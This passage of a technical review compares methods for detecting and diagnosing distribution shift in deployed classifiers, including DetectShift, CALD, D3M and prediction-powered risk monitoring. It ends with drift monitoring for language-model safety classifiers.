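The 50% scores come from the scoring method. ADWIN, DDM, Page–Hinkley and D3 don't classify the changes they detect, so Oda counted every alarm from the first three, which track errors, as "real" and every alarm from D3 as "virtual". The false-alarm comparison is fairer. Oda tried to tune the detectors to raise no false alarms on stationary streams. No DDM setting achieved this, and Page–Hinkley achieved it only at a threshold that missed every SEA change. The new monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which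 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

WATCH was much faster on strong changes. It needed 34–51 cases to detect the STAGGER change and 55–103 to detect the input shift. In a clinic with 50 patients a day, those delays amount to a day or two, while a delay of 500 cases would last ten days. WATCH did worse on the subtler SEA change, where it missed three of five changes and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect the others. It also raised false alarms on two of five stationary streams at every threshold tried. These results are for Oda's re-implementation, and the benchmark does not score WATCH's ability to adapt to mild shifts.

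The new monitor also repeats its tests at every block of data. Oda's alternative version uses betting tests instead, which increases the delay by about 20%. The difference matters most for borderline changes, where repeated testing reached a decision in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two possible answers, while the betting version usually waited for more data.

None of the four families contains a compound shift, so the perfect typing score applies only to single shifts. The companion paper has a more relevant test, in which Oda used public datasets on electricity prices and forest cover to construct pairs of samples with no shift, an input shift, a rule change, or both. When plotted by I_x and D, the four types fell into separate regions, and Oda describes the classification as near-perfect. This is good evidence that the measurements can identify both components of a compound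 shift, at least when the changes are designed to be clear.

### Insects at different temperatures

The best natural test uses INSECTS, a set of data streams in which a model identifies insects from optical sensor readings. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes how the dataset's creators ordered the readings by temperature and then removed temperature from the data, to make it the only source of drift.

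Oda used a version with five abrupt changes. All five were mixed, with I_x between 0.26 and 0.31 and D between 0.13 and 0.24. An input-only monitor would have missed the rule change, and an error tracker would have given no information about the inputs. The benchmark records only when the temperature changed, so nobody knows the true size of either part. The result therefore confirms that the monitor detects the changes but does not show that it divides them correctly.

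A single cause can produce both kinds of shift. In this stream, temperature alone changed both the readings and the link between readings and species. If the stream included temperature as an input, some of the rule change might count as input change instead, as happened when Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the census data.

D was also useful for recognising old conditions. It was at most 0.03 between three of the six segments, which suggests that the same conditions had returned. The system in *Evidence Before Expansion* (Oda, 2026) used such comparisons to decide whether to bring back an old model, train a new one or wait. It kept 13 models on INSECTS, compared with 18–52 for systems that swap models between datasets. When its betting tests never restarted, evidence accumulated over a long stable period outweighed a recent change, and the system wrongly reused an old model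 half the time. Restarting the tests regularly eliminated this error.

### What the verdict saves

Oda then tested whether the verdicts lead to better decisions. Each retraining used 2,000 labels:

| Policy | SEA accuracy | STAGGER accuracy | Accuracy after input shift | Labels used after input shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
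| Retrain only after "real" | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

Retraining after the input shift gained only 0.2 percentage points, so skipping it was sensible. The claim that skipping it saves labels is less convincing, because the monitor needs labels for the recent window to exclude a rule change, and an operator who already has those labels can retrain on them with little extra labelling. The main benefits of skipping retraining may be less computing time and a lower risk of replacing a model that works.

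The experiment didn't include a compound shift. All of these results also come from a single author, mostly on small simulated streams, and no one else seems to have replicated them yet.

### When labels arrive late

Late labels delay the detection of rule changes. When Oda held back labels for 1,000 cases, the monitor took 2,300 cases instead of 1,300 to detect a rule change, and with a delay of 2,000 cases it took 3,300. It detected input shifts as quickly as before.

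A compound shift could cause a worse problem, in which the monitor never reports the rule change. The input change would set off an alarm before the labels arrived, so the verdict would be "virtual". After an alarm, the monitor resets its reference window using data from after the change. Once the labels arrived, both windows would follow the new rule, so D would be close to zero even though the rule had changed. Oda didn't test this combination. Keeping the old reference data until the labels arrive should prevent the problem.

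While fraud labels are delayed, a monitor can miss a change in the rule that links inputs to labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, trained a simple fraud model on 30 days of online transactions, then monitored its scores, inputs and confidence over five more 30-day windows without using labels. The monitor flagged all five windows when Solozobov added noise to the inputs, whether or not he also flipped some labels. It flagged none when he relabelled frauds as legitimate and left the inputs unchanged.

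The last result was guaranteed, since nothing the monitor could see had changed. The perfect scores are also optimistic, because a window counted as flagged if it differed from the same window without the added changes, a comparison no real operator could make. The mixed case is more informative. Solozobov combined the signals into a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supports decisions about the model. These are the scores in the final window:

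| Change | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Inputs and labels | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The mixed shift was clearly the worse of the two when measured with labels, but it looked milder without them because its inputs contained less noise. An operator can therefore detect a compound shift from its inputs and still badly underestimate its severity.

Using the model's own predictions in place of the missing labels doesn't help. Oda (2026) points out in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* that D would then always be zero, since the predictions add no information beyond what is in the inputs.

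Which labels arrive can also bias performance estimates. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) explains that if delays are unrelated to the model's decisions and the true answers, the estimates are late but not biased. Bias appears when, for example, a bank learns about repayment only for the loans it approved.

Delays that depend on the answer could make it look as if the rule has changed when it hasn't. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples receives positive biopsy results at once, while half of the negative ones are still outstanding. Of 100 flagged patients, 50 are sick and 50 healthy, but the results so far cover all 50 sick patients and only 25 healthy ones, so the share of sick patients appears to have risen from 50% to 67%, almost as much as in the epidemic. Prati and de Faria fill in the missing answers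 with the model's calibrated probabilities. This recovered recall (sensitivity) in some of their real datasets, but only partly corrected precision.

### Testing four distributions with DetectShift

Splitting a shift into changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) doesn't measure label shift separately. An epidemic that makes a disease more common changes both, so Oda's monitor could return "real" and recommend retraining when recalibration would be enough. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) introduced DetectShift, which also measures changes in P(Y) and P(X|Y).

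It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each new case, take the logarithm of how many times more common such a case is in the new data than in the old, then average over the new data. The total divergence splits in two ways:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

KL(X,Y) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

Applying these formulas to the hospital shows why both are useful. Here X is only whether the classifier flags a patient, and Y is whether the patient is sick:

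| Event | X | Y given X | Y | X given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic only | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Scanner only | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Both, on a smaller scale | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

The first two numbers in each row add up to the same total as the last two, apart from rounding. In the bottom row, the change in P(Y|X) is close to zero because the epidemic makes a flagged patient more likely to be sick and the scanner makes the same patient less likely to be sick, so the two effects nearly cancel. With a monitor that splits the data only into P(X) and P(Y|X), this would look like a pure input shift. Splitting the data into P(Y) and P(X|Y) correctly shows that the label mix and the appearance of each class both changed.

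Prati and de Faria get a similar benefit by tracking recall and specificity, the share of healthy patients the model correctly leaves unflagged. The epidemic changes neither rate, but the new scanner lowers specificity from 90% to about 81%. In their experiments, a detector based on these two rates raised no excess false alarms under label shift, unlike detectors that track the overall error rate.

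DetectShift trains classifiers to tell old cases from new ones, as Oda's method does, and converts their probabilities into estimates of the divergences. It gets the conditional terms by subtraction. To decide whether a divergence is larger than chance would produce, it generates many artificial versions of the data without the shift in question:

- For X, Y or both together, it shuffles all the cases, as in any permutation test.
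- For X given Y, it shuffles only among cases with the same label. A change in the label mix therefore can't cause excess false alarms.
- For Y given X, it fits a model of the labels and replaces each new label with a random draw from that model. The false-alarm rate is only approximate here, because it depends on how accurate the model is.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested simultaneous shifts by varying two at a time over a grid, with 100 simulations at each point. One grid combined changes in the label mix with changes in how each class looks. The other combined changes in the inputs with changes in the rule. Each test responded to the shift it was designed to detect and not to the other. An operator needs this behaviour to identify which shift has occurred, but the data were unusually easy because they came from normal distributions for which logistic regression, the classifier used, has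 exactly the right form.

In harder tests on images and product reviews, Maia Polo and colleagues changed only the label mix. DetectShift found changes in X, Y and Y given X, but correctly found none in X given Y. Because X given Y had not changed, the three positive results could be attributed to a single label shift. The other methods they tried missed the change in Y given X.

Another experiment gradually mixed a second set of handwritten digits into MNIST. DetectShift found changes in X and in X given Y, but no clear change in Y or in Y given X, which suggested reweighting. A reweighted model did predict better than an unadjusted one.

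The results on natural data are harder to check. In Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, the inputs drifted from the beginning. From February 2020, when the outcome period partly overlapped the pandemic, a growing share of the total shift came from P(Y) and P(Y|X). Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment periods, were responsible. In Brazilian exam results, every shift test was positive in every year after 2017. When all the tests are positive, they suggest retraining from scratch, which is reasonable, but the operator learns little about the causes.

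DetectShift compares batches and was not designed for streams. An operator could run it on each day's or month's data, but would have to correct for the repeated tests. DetectShift also needs some labels from the new data.

### Inputs that do not overlap

DetectShift assumes that every kind of case in the new data also occurs in the old data. This assumption fails if, for example, the old data come from a hospital that treated only 60-year-olds and the new data come from one that treats only 70-year-olds. The old data don't show how likely a 70-year-old was to be sick, so no calculation can show whether the rule linking age to sickness has changed for 70-year-olds. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values in such cases.

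Oda's monitor returns "incomparable" in such cases, which even minor changes can cause. When Oda rotated photographs by 15–60° and compared them using a large image network, I_x reached about 99% of its maximum, although the pictures still showed the same objects with the same labels. A 90° rotation gave only 48%. Rotating a picture by 90° only rearranges its pixels, while the other angles require software to recompute them, which leaves traces that the classifier detects.

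A new hospital scanner could leave traces of this kind on every image. The monitor might then return "incomparable" whether or not an epidemic had also begun. Harmonising the images first, or comparing only features that matter for the diagnosis, might restore enough overlap to measure any remaining change.

Chen and Xia instead compare neighbouring cases. They use optimal transport, which pairs old inputs with new ones to minimise the total distance within pairs. A small extra term ensures that there is only one best pairing. The method then measures how much the label distributions differ within pairs. If the inputs haven't shifted and each input has only one possible label, each old input can pair with an identical new one, and the result equals the usual measure of concept shift.

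The result always exists, but it doesn't always indicate a rule change. Suppose the risk of disease is 10% at age 60 and 20% at age 70 in both hospitals. Pairing the 60-year-olds with the 70-year-olds gives a concept shift of 0.10, although both hospitals follow the same rule. Oda's D would be zero here. "Incomparable" is the safer answer when the goal is to identify the type of shift.

Chen and Xia's number is better suited to limiting how much a model's error can grow. They prove that the error on new data is at most the old error plus two terms:

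new error ≤ old error + A × input shift + B × concept shift

A depends on how sharply the model's output changes with its input and how strongly the loss responds to that output. B depends on how strongly the loss responds to the label. In a contest to predict enzyme stability, the researchers trained a model on 60 enzyme families and applied it to 120 others. The estimated limit followed the actual errors closely, and the concept-shift term made up much of the limit. On photographs, paintings and sketches of the same kinds of objects, the limit was much looser but still followed the trend in the errors.

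Random outcomes inflate the estimate further, because the method compares one observed label with another. In the two hospitals, a random 60-year-old and a random 70-year-old have different disease statuses 26% of the time, so the method would estimate a concept shift of 0.26. Its own definition gives 0.10, and the rule hasn't changed. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears when each input has only one possible label. Medical outcomes are rarely that predictable, so a hospital that used the estimate to look for rule changes would often detect one that hadn't happened.

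## Alarms for lost accuracy instead of shift type

An operator who can't tell which shifts have occurred can still try to find out whether the model has become less accurate. This is appealing when several shifts occur together, because accuracy is a single number no matter what changed.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove a formula that shows why the operator needs no list of combinations:

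accuracy lost = average over the old cases of (r − 1) × e

Here e is 1 if the model gets a case wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and r is how many times as common that pairing of input and label is in the new data as in the old data. The old data must contain every pairing that occurs in the new data. In the masked shift at the invented hospital, the prevalence halves and a new scanner raises the false-positive rate. Missed sick patients made up 1% of all patients before the shift and become half as common. Healthy patients who were flagged made up 9% and become 1.5 times as common. The loss of accuracy is −0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 4 percentage points, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how much of each change came from the scanner.

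The drawback is that the alarm gives no hint about the repair. Three different compound shifts at the hospital all lower accuracy from 90% to 86%:

- The prevalence rises to 15%, and the scanner raises the false-positive rate to about 14.7%.
- The prevalence falls to 5%, and the scanner raises the false-positive rate to about 14.2%.
- The prevalence rises to 20%, and the scanner lowers the sensitivity to 70%.

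In the first two cases, the classifier's main problem is that it flags healthy patients. In the last one, it misses 60 of 200 sick patients, which is more urgent. A monitor that tracks only accuracy would give the same reading in every case.

Operators wouldn't need to identify the type of shift if one repair worked for every shift. Nguyen and colleagues tested one candidate, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a model for tabular data trained on simulated gradual drift. Across 15 shifted datasets, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the standard version. It was 3.8 points more accurate on one dataset and 8.0 points less accurate on another, so an operator would still want to know what had changed before switching to it.

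### One change in the data, different losses

The same new data can harm one model much more than another. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and tested them on two others, AID and UCMerced, using only the classes that the collections share. The networks lost this much accuracy, in percentage points:

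| Network | AID | UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

They also tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 photographs for changes in the images. Detection generally improved with larger windows, and the best test caught most of the shifted windows even with 16 photographs. Detectors that score one image at a time were faster but weaker, with AUROCs of 71–77% for ResNet-18 on UCMerced.

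An alarm about the AID photographs would be equally correct for all three networks, although ResNet-18 lost twice as much accuracy as ViT-B/16. Change detection can't measure that difference. Almansour and Tonguz measured the losses with the correct labels and didn't try to estimate them without labels, so their study doesn't show that performance estimation can measure it either. Their detection score also counts only alarms on shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

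The collections differ in the places they cover and in their image characteristics. Almansour and Tonguz acknowledge that such comparisons "can combine multiple sources of variation". The differences between the collections are probably natural compound shifts, but nobody has measured the components.

### How CALD tests a batch

Nguyen and colleagues developed CALD, a monitor meant to detect lost accuracy without new labels. It is for tabular foundation models, which can make predictions for a table they weren't trained on. The operator supplies some labelled rows and some unlabelled ones, and the model predicts the missing labels in a single pass. The two models in the study, TabPFN and TabICL, learned to do this from millions of synthetic tables. Each model's last layers, called the decoder, turn an internal representation of each row into class probabilities.

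CALD needs a small "anchor" set of labelled cases from the period when the model worked. It then does the following:

1. Record the model's predictions for a batch of new cases.
2. Train the decoder briefly towards two goals: give the correct labels on the anchor set, and give different answers from the recorded ones on the new batch.
3. Measure the loss on the anchor set after this training, then restore the original decoder.
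4. Compare this anchor loss with a calibration record, which comes from repeating the procedure on batches known to be unshifted.
5. Raise an alarm if the anchor loss is lower than 95% of the record.

A low anchor loss is the bad sign because it suggests that the model represents the new cases differently from the anchor cases. If the new cases resemble the anchor cases, the decoder can't change its answers on one group without damaging its answers on the other, so the anchor loss stays high. If their internal representation is different, the decoder can change its answers on the new cases and still fit the anchor set. The model also tends to be less confident about unfamiliar cases, so smaller changes can push it away from its first answers.

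For one small training step, the change in the anchor loss is approximately

−η (g·g + g·h)

where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the anchor loss and h is the gradient of the disagreement loss. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Suppose η is 0.1 and g is (1, 0). On an unshifted batch, h might be (−0.8, 0.6), which partly opposes g, and the anchor loss falls by only 0.02. On a shifted batch, h might be (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g, and the loss falls by 0.1.

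None of these steps uses the correct labels of the new cases. CALD measures how easily the decoder can treat the new cases differently from the old ones, which often accompanies lost accuracy but isn't the same thing.

### Results on harmful and harmless shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets, with batches of 128 cases and a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data. They call a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 meet that standard. On these, CALD should raise an alarm:

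| Harmful shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments that mention identity groups | 7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| A re-collected version of CIFAR-10 | 12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Heart patients, Cleveland to Hungary | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| Photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches | 27.9 | 100% | 100% |
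| Forest types at higher elevation | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |

On the other seven, it should stay silent:

| Harmless shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Alarms, TabPFN | Alarms, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men to women | −9.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Hospital readmission, emergency to elective patients | −2.3 | 92% | 100% |
| Product reviews by new reviewers | 1.5 | 8% | 13% |
| Credit default, university to graduate school | 2.8 | 100% | 24% |
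| Income in different US states | 3.1 | 2% | 58% |
| Bank marketing before and after September 2008 | 4.4 | 98% | 100% |
| Faces, from blond men and non-blond women to non-blond men and blond women | 4.5 | 73% | 3% |

CALD works well on harmful shifts with TabICL, but it raises far too many alarms on harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues say openly that it isn't immune to them, and claim only that no other method they tried offers as good a trade-off. Averaging their published rates over each group of seven gives a less clear picture:

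| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Output-based test | 88% | 53% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 83% |

GradOrth scores how much of a case's representation lies in directions typical of the old data. The claim holds for TabICL. But with TabPFN, the much simpler output-based test had the same false-alarm rate as CALD and detected more harmful shifts.

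On the shift from men to women, where accuracy rose, the anchor losses for the two groups separated perfectly, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. CALD never raised an alarm there because it only checks for a fall in anchor loss. The same reversal occurred for TabICL on the faces and TabPFN on income in different states, two of the other cells with almost no false alarms. On the product reviews, the anchor loss barely changed. CALD's best results on harmless shifts therefore came from a weak or reversed signal, which gives little reason to expect that it will avoid a false alarm on the next harmless shift.

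The 4.8-point threshold is the smallest drop that Nguyen and colleagues could distinguish from chance with 1,280 cases per dataset, not a judgement about how much loss an operator can accept. With 5,000 cases, the same formula would give a threshold of about 2.4 points, and four of the seven "harmless" shifts would count as harmful if the measured losses stayed the same. One of the four is the bank's shift, where the new calls came after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. An operator might well want an alarm about its 4.4-point loss. The listed losses are for TabPFN, and as the aerial photographs show, another model may lose more or less on the same data.

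To reduce false alarms, Nguyen and colleagues added the condition that the model's average confidence must also have fallen. In a separate test with TabPFN, this cut the alarm rate from 50% to 17% on harmless shifts, but only from 80% to 77% on harmful ones. They present the confidence condition as an addition to CALD, but in their results, the alarm rate for falling confidence alone averages 97% on harmful shifts and 24% on harmless ones. Using confidence alone is arguably better than the combination, and it requires no training.

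Confidence did much worse in the main comparison than in the later test, probably because the version in the main comparison also counted a rise in confidence as a sign of shift. On the shift from men to women, it raised an alarm every time in the main comparison and never in the later test. A monitor for lost accuracy should react only to a fall in confidence. It would still miss lost accuracy in a model that remains confident when it is wrong.

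### What the theory covers

CALD guarantees that, with 50 batches in the calibration record, the chance of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. The guarantee requires the operator to fix the training settings in advance. The main results don't meet that condition, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for each dataset after looking at both unshifted and shifted batches. A single fixed learning rate worked about as well on average, with a false-alarm rate of about 6.5% on six unshifted datasets. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless shifts, which are the harder problem.

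The main theorem concerns detection. It proves that the anchor loss is lower on average for shifted data if

ε < γ / B

where ε measures how much the representations of the new cases still overlap with those of the anchor cases, γ measures how strongly the two training goals conflict on unshifted data, and B is a constant. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks and admit that the condition failed on all of them. The estimates of ε were at least 0.497, while the right-hand side was never above 0.0083.

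Their explanation is that none of the shifts was extreme enough. That could account for the large values of ε. But γ depends only on the model and the unshifted data, and its estimate was negative on eight of the ten. On those eight, no shift, however extreme, could satisfy the condition.

The mechanism has better support. The researchers measured the conflict between the two gradients during training and found that it was weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten benchmarks. The effect was weakest or reversed on the heart data and CIFAR-10, the same two benchmarks where the anchor loss hardly differed. This is evidence that CALD works for roughly the stated reason, but it does not guarantee that CALD will detect a given shift.

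### Tests by type of shift

Nguyen and colleagues also created label shifts and concept shifts on purpose in ten datasets. For label shift, they changed the class mix and kept the appearance of each class. For concept shift, they swapped the labels according to a fixed rule and left the inputs alone. They measured how well CALD's anchor loss separated the altered batches from ordinary ones, using TabPFN and two random seeds. These are the AUROCs for six of the datasets:

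| Dataset | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in US states | 56% | 99% | 54% | 61 |
| Tumour slides | 55% | 98% | 55% | 91 |
| Birds | 56% | 92% | 56% | 98 |
| Bank marketing | 61% | 57% | 60% | 83 |
| Forest types | 57% | 100% | 79% | 87 |
| Heart patients | 88% | 76% | 87% | 52 |

On nine of the ten datasets, concept shift cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points while detection stayed within 3 points of its no-shift level. This is expected of any monitor that uses only inputs. The forest data were the exception, because the sampling method had slightly changed the inputs as well.

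Label shift barely changed accuracy, but CALD detected it strongly on seven datasets. It missed the shift in the bank and readmission data, where the classes have similar inputs, so a new class mix hardly changes P(X). In this experiment, CALD mostly raised alarms about shifts that did little harm and missed ones that severely reduced accuracy.

The AUROC of 88% on the supposedly unshifted heart data means that those batches already differed from the calibration batches. Part of the 71% detection rate in the main results may come from that difference rather than from the move from Cleveland to Hungary.

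Nguyen and colleagues never combined the two artificial shifts. Some of their natural datasets probably contain compound shifts, since hospitals in different countries are likely to differ in patients, equipment and diagnostic habits, but the researchers didn't separate these shifts into their components.

Their concept shift swaps labels, which doesn't change anything that CALD uses. Adding it to a label shift would therefore leave the anchor loss exactly the same as for the label shift alone. On the income data, CALD would separate the batches with an AUROC of 99% whether the model had lost almost no accuracy or most of it. If the model had lost most of its accuracy, the alarm would be correct, but only because the nearly harmless label shift happened to accompany the harmful concept shift.

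### Disagreement between plausible models

D3M, an earlier monitor from a team with the same first author, also works without new labels. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) designed it for ordinary classifiers and describe it in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. The developer gives the network a probabilistic last layer, which produces a range of plausible class scores for each input. Different draws from that range usually give the same predicted class for familiar inputs, but often give different classes for inputs whose class the training data don't clearly determine.

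1. For a batch of new cases, compute the model's average prediction for each case.
2. Draw many alternative sets of predictions from the last layer.
3. For each set, compute the share of cases where it disagrees with the average prediction, and keep the largest share.
4. Raise an alarm if that share is higher than in, say, 90% of batches from held-out data known to be unshifted.

Suppose the largest disagreement is below 5 out of 20 cases in 90% of unshifted batches. A new batch whose largest disagreement is 8 out of 20 would then raise an alarm.

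D3M needs no training after deployment and no access to the original training data, which may be private. Detectron, the main alternative, needs both. If nothing has changed, the chosen threshold sets D3M's false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and avoids flagging harmless ones, under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. Those assumptions must rule out a pure concept shift, because D3M also uses only inputs.

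They tested it on three harmful shifts at a 10% false-alarm rate. These are the detection rates with 10 and 50 new cases:

| Shift | D3M | Detectron | Output-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38%, 69% | 24%, 82% | 13%, 46% |
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 | 40%, 74% | 37%, 83% | 7%, 12% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 89%, 99% | 97%, 96% | 16%, 87% |

D3M comes close to Detectron with much less computation, but its results are noisy. On the heart data, its detection rate with 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, and it detected the shift less often with 20 patients (25%) than with 10. A domain classifier detected the same shift 98% of the time with 50 patients, so monitoring for harm wasn't always better than monitoring for change.

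The evidence on harmless shifts comes from a model that predicted death within 14 days from hospital patients' records. After training on data from before 2018, the model lost little or no performance in later six-month periods, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18–52 and tested it on mixtures with other age groups, performance fell clearly and D3M detected the shift about as well as its rivals. The age mixtures may well have changed the death rate along with the inputs, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. One harmless shift is also a much easier test than the seven used to test CALD, which would have looked reliable on some of those seven too.

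### Adding a few labels

A small stream of correct labels removes the main weakness of both monitors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* extends the fully labelled method of Podkopaev and Ramdas to cases where most of the new data have no labels. A second model, or the deployed model itself, supplies synthetic labels for everything. The few correct labels then show how far off the synthetic ones are:

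estimated risk = synthetic risk on unlabelled cases + (true risk − synthetic risk) on labelled cases

For example, suppose the error rate measured with synthetic labels is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 10% on the labelled cases, but the correct labels give 18% on the labelled cases. The synthetic rate is 8 points too low there, so adding 8 points to the 12% gives an estimate of 20%. In the full version, a weight on the synthetic terms makes the estimate rely less on them when the synthetic labels are poor.

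The estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, because the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same current distribution and the errors in the synthetic labels cancel on average. This holds whichever shifts have occurred. If a pure concept shift makes the deployed model worse, CALD and D3M can't detect it, but the model will make more errors on the labelled cases.

The monitor averages the risk over the whole deployment. It raises an alarm when a lower limit on this average exceeds an upper limit on the old risk by more than the chosen tolerance. The operator sets a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and this bound requires no assumption about the type of shift. Any alarm raised while the average risk is within tolerance counts as false, so the guarantee, unlike CALD's, also covers harmless shifts.

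In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The table gives the approximate step at which the average risk passed the tolerance and the step at which each monitor raised its alarm:

| Task | Tolerance passed | With synthetic labels | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Harder questions for a small language model | 280 | 500 | 530 |

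A monitor without correct labels never raised an alarm on the images in the period tested. The synthetic labels shortened the delay by a modest but useful 20% on the images and 12% on the questions. Better labelling models shortened it more. On the questions, the alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at about step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest tested.

The default limit on false alarms in these experiments was 25%, which many operators would find too high, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. The long-run average adds further delay. If a model works normally for 1,000 steps and its error rate then rises by 10 percentage points, the average takes another 1,000 steps to pass a 5-point tolerance. Restarting the average regularly would help, but the false-alarm limit would have to be divided among the restarts.

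The labelled cases also have to be a random sample of current cases. Labels from follow-up of flagged patients alone are not a random sample, nor are biopsy results that arrive sooner when they are positive.

The main experiments changed one thing at a time, so they don't measure detection delays under compound shifts. The false-alarm guarantee still applies to compound shifts, and the labels can also help with diagnosis after an alarm. Suppose the hospital has correct labels for 760 random patients since the masked shift began. About 38 are sick, compared with 76 expected at the old prevalence. The classifier flagged about 103 of the 722 healthy patients, compared with 72 expected at the old false-positive rate. Both differences are too large to be chance, so the engineers could use the same labels that revealed the loss of accuracy to identify both the fall in prevalence and the scanner's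 false positives.

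## Drift monitors for language-model safety classifiers

Many chatbot operators rely on a safety classifier, a model that takes a user's prompt, the chatbot's reply or both, and outputs the probability that the content is unsafe. The application blocks anything that scores above a threshold, such as 0.5. The operator may never learn which prompts were actually harmful.

Suppose a company launches its chatbot in a second country. The new users write in another language, ask about other topics and hold longer conversations, and more of them send harmful prompts. These changes can mask each other, as they did at the hospital. If the share of prompts that are harmful doubles from 2% to 4% while the classifier's detection rate for them falls from 90% to 45%, it still correctly blocks 1.8% of all prompts, but the harmful prompts it misses rise from 0.2% to 2.2% of all prompts.

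### A sliding-window test on safety scores

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no labels. After each prompt, the monitor compares the classifier's latest 100 scores with its first 100 and raises an alarm if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those maxima. About 3% of similar streams should then cause a false alarm. But with only 50 streams, the threshold depends on the few with the largest maxima.

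Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted set. There were four classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which are small, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are built on much larger language models. There were also five shifted sets:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
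- real prompts from public red-team collections, which Leong calls temporal shift although they aren't in date order
- prompts altered to evade a classifier

With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, this made 800 runs.

The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, but in 68 runs it did so before the shift began. In 45 runs, including seven of those 68, it also raised an alarm on a separate harmless stream. These false alarms account for all the failures. Leong excludes the affected runs, which leaves 694 successful detections, or 86.8% of runs.

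On the separate harmless streams, false-alarm rates ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. The early alarms are more worrying because the monitor raised a false alarm before the shift in 8.5% of runs, after checking at most 300 harmless prompts, a number that a popular chatbot could receive within seconds. It checked so few because it starts checking only after it has processed twice its window length.

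The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one. These are the averages over both windows for four of the shifted sets:

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Red-team prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 47.2 | 42.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 43.9 | 27.6 |

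Across all five sets, the choice of classifier accounted for 24.8% of the variance in delays and the type of shift for 23.9%. Their interaction accounted for another 18.6%, so the effect of a shift depended on the classifier. For example, ShieldGemma's delay was three times as long for paraphrases as for red-team prompts, while DeBERTa's was only a fifth longer.

The 18.6% figure is fragile because it excludes 106 runs. When Leong assigned long delays to those runs, the interaction fell to 2–3%. The lower figure isn't a good estimate either, because it treats false alarms as missed shifts. Still, the differences in the table are large enough that an operator shouldn't expect one classifier's delays to apply to another.

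### Harmful prompts against a harmless reference

The harmful share of prompts rose from 0% in the reference set to nearly 100% in the shifted set, and the wording or language changed at the same time. This is a compound shift, but the experiment can't show which change caused an alarm. Separating their effects would require harmless prompts in Singlish, to change only the language, and ordinary harmful prompts in English, to change mainly the harmful share.

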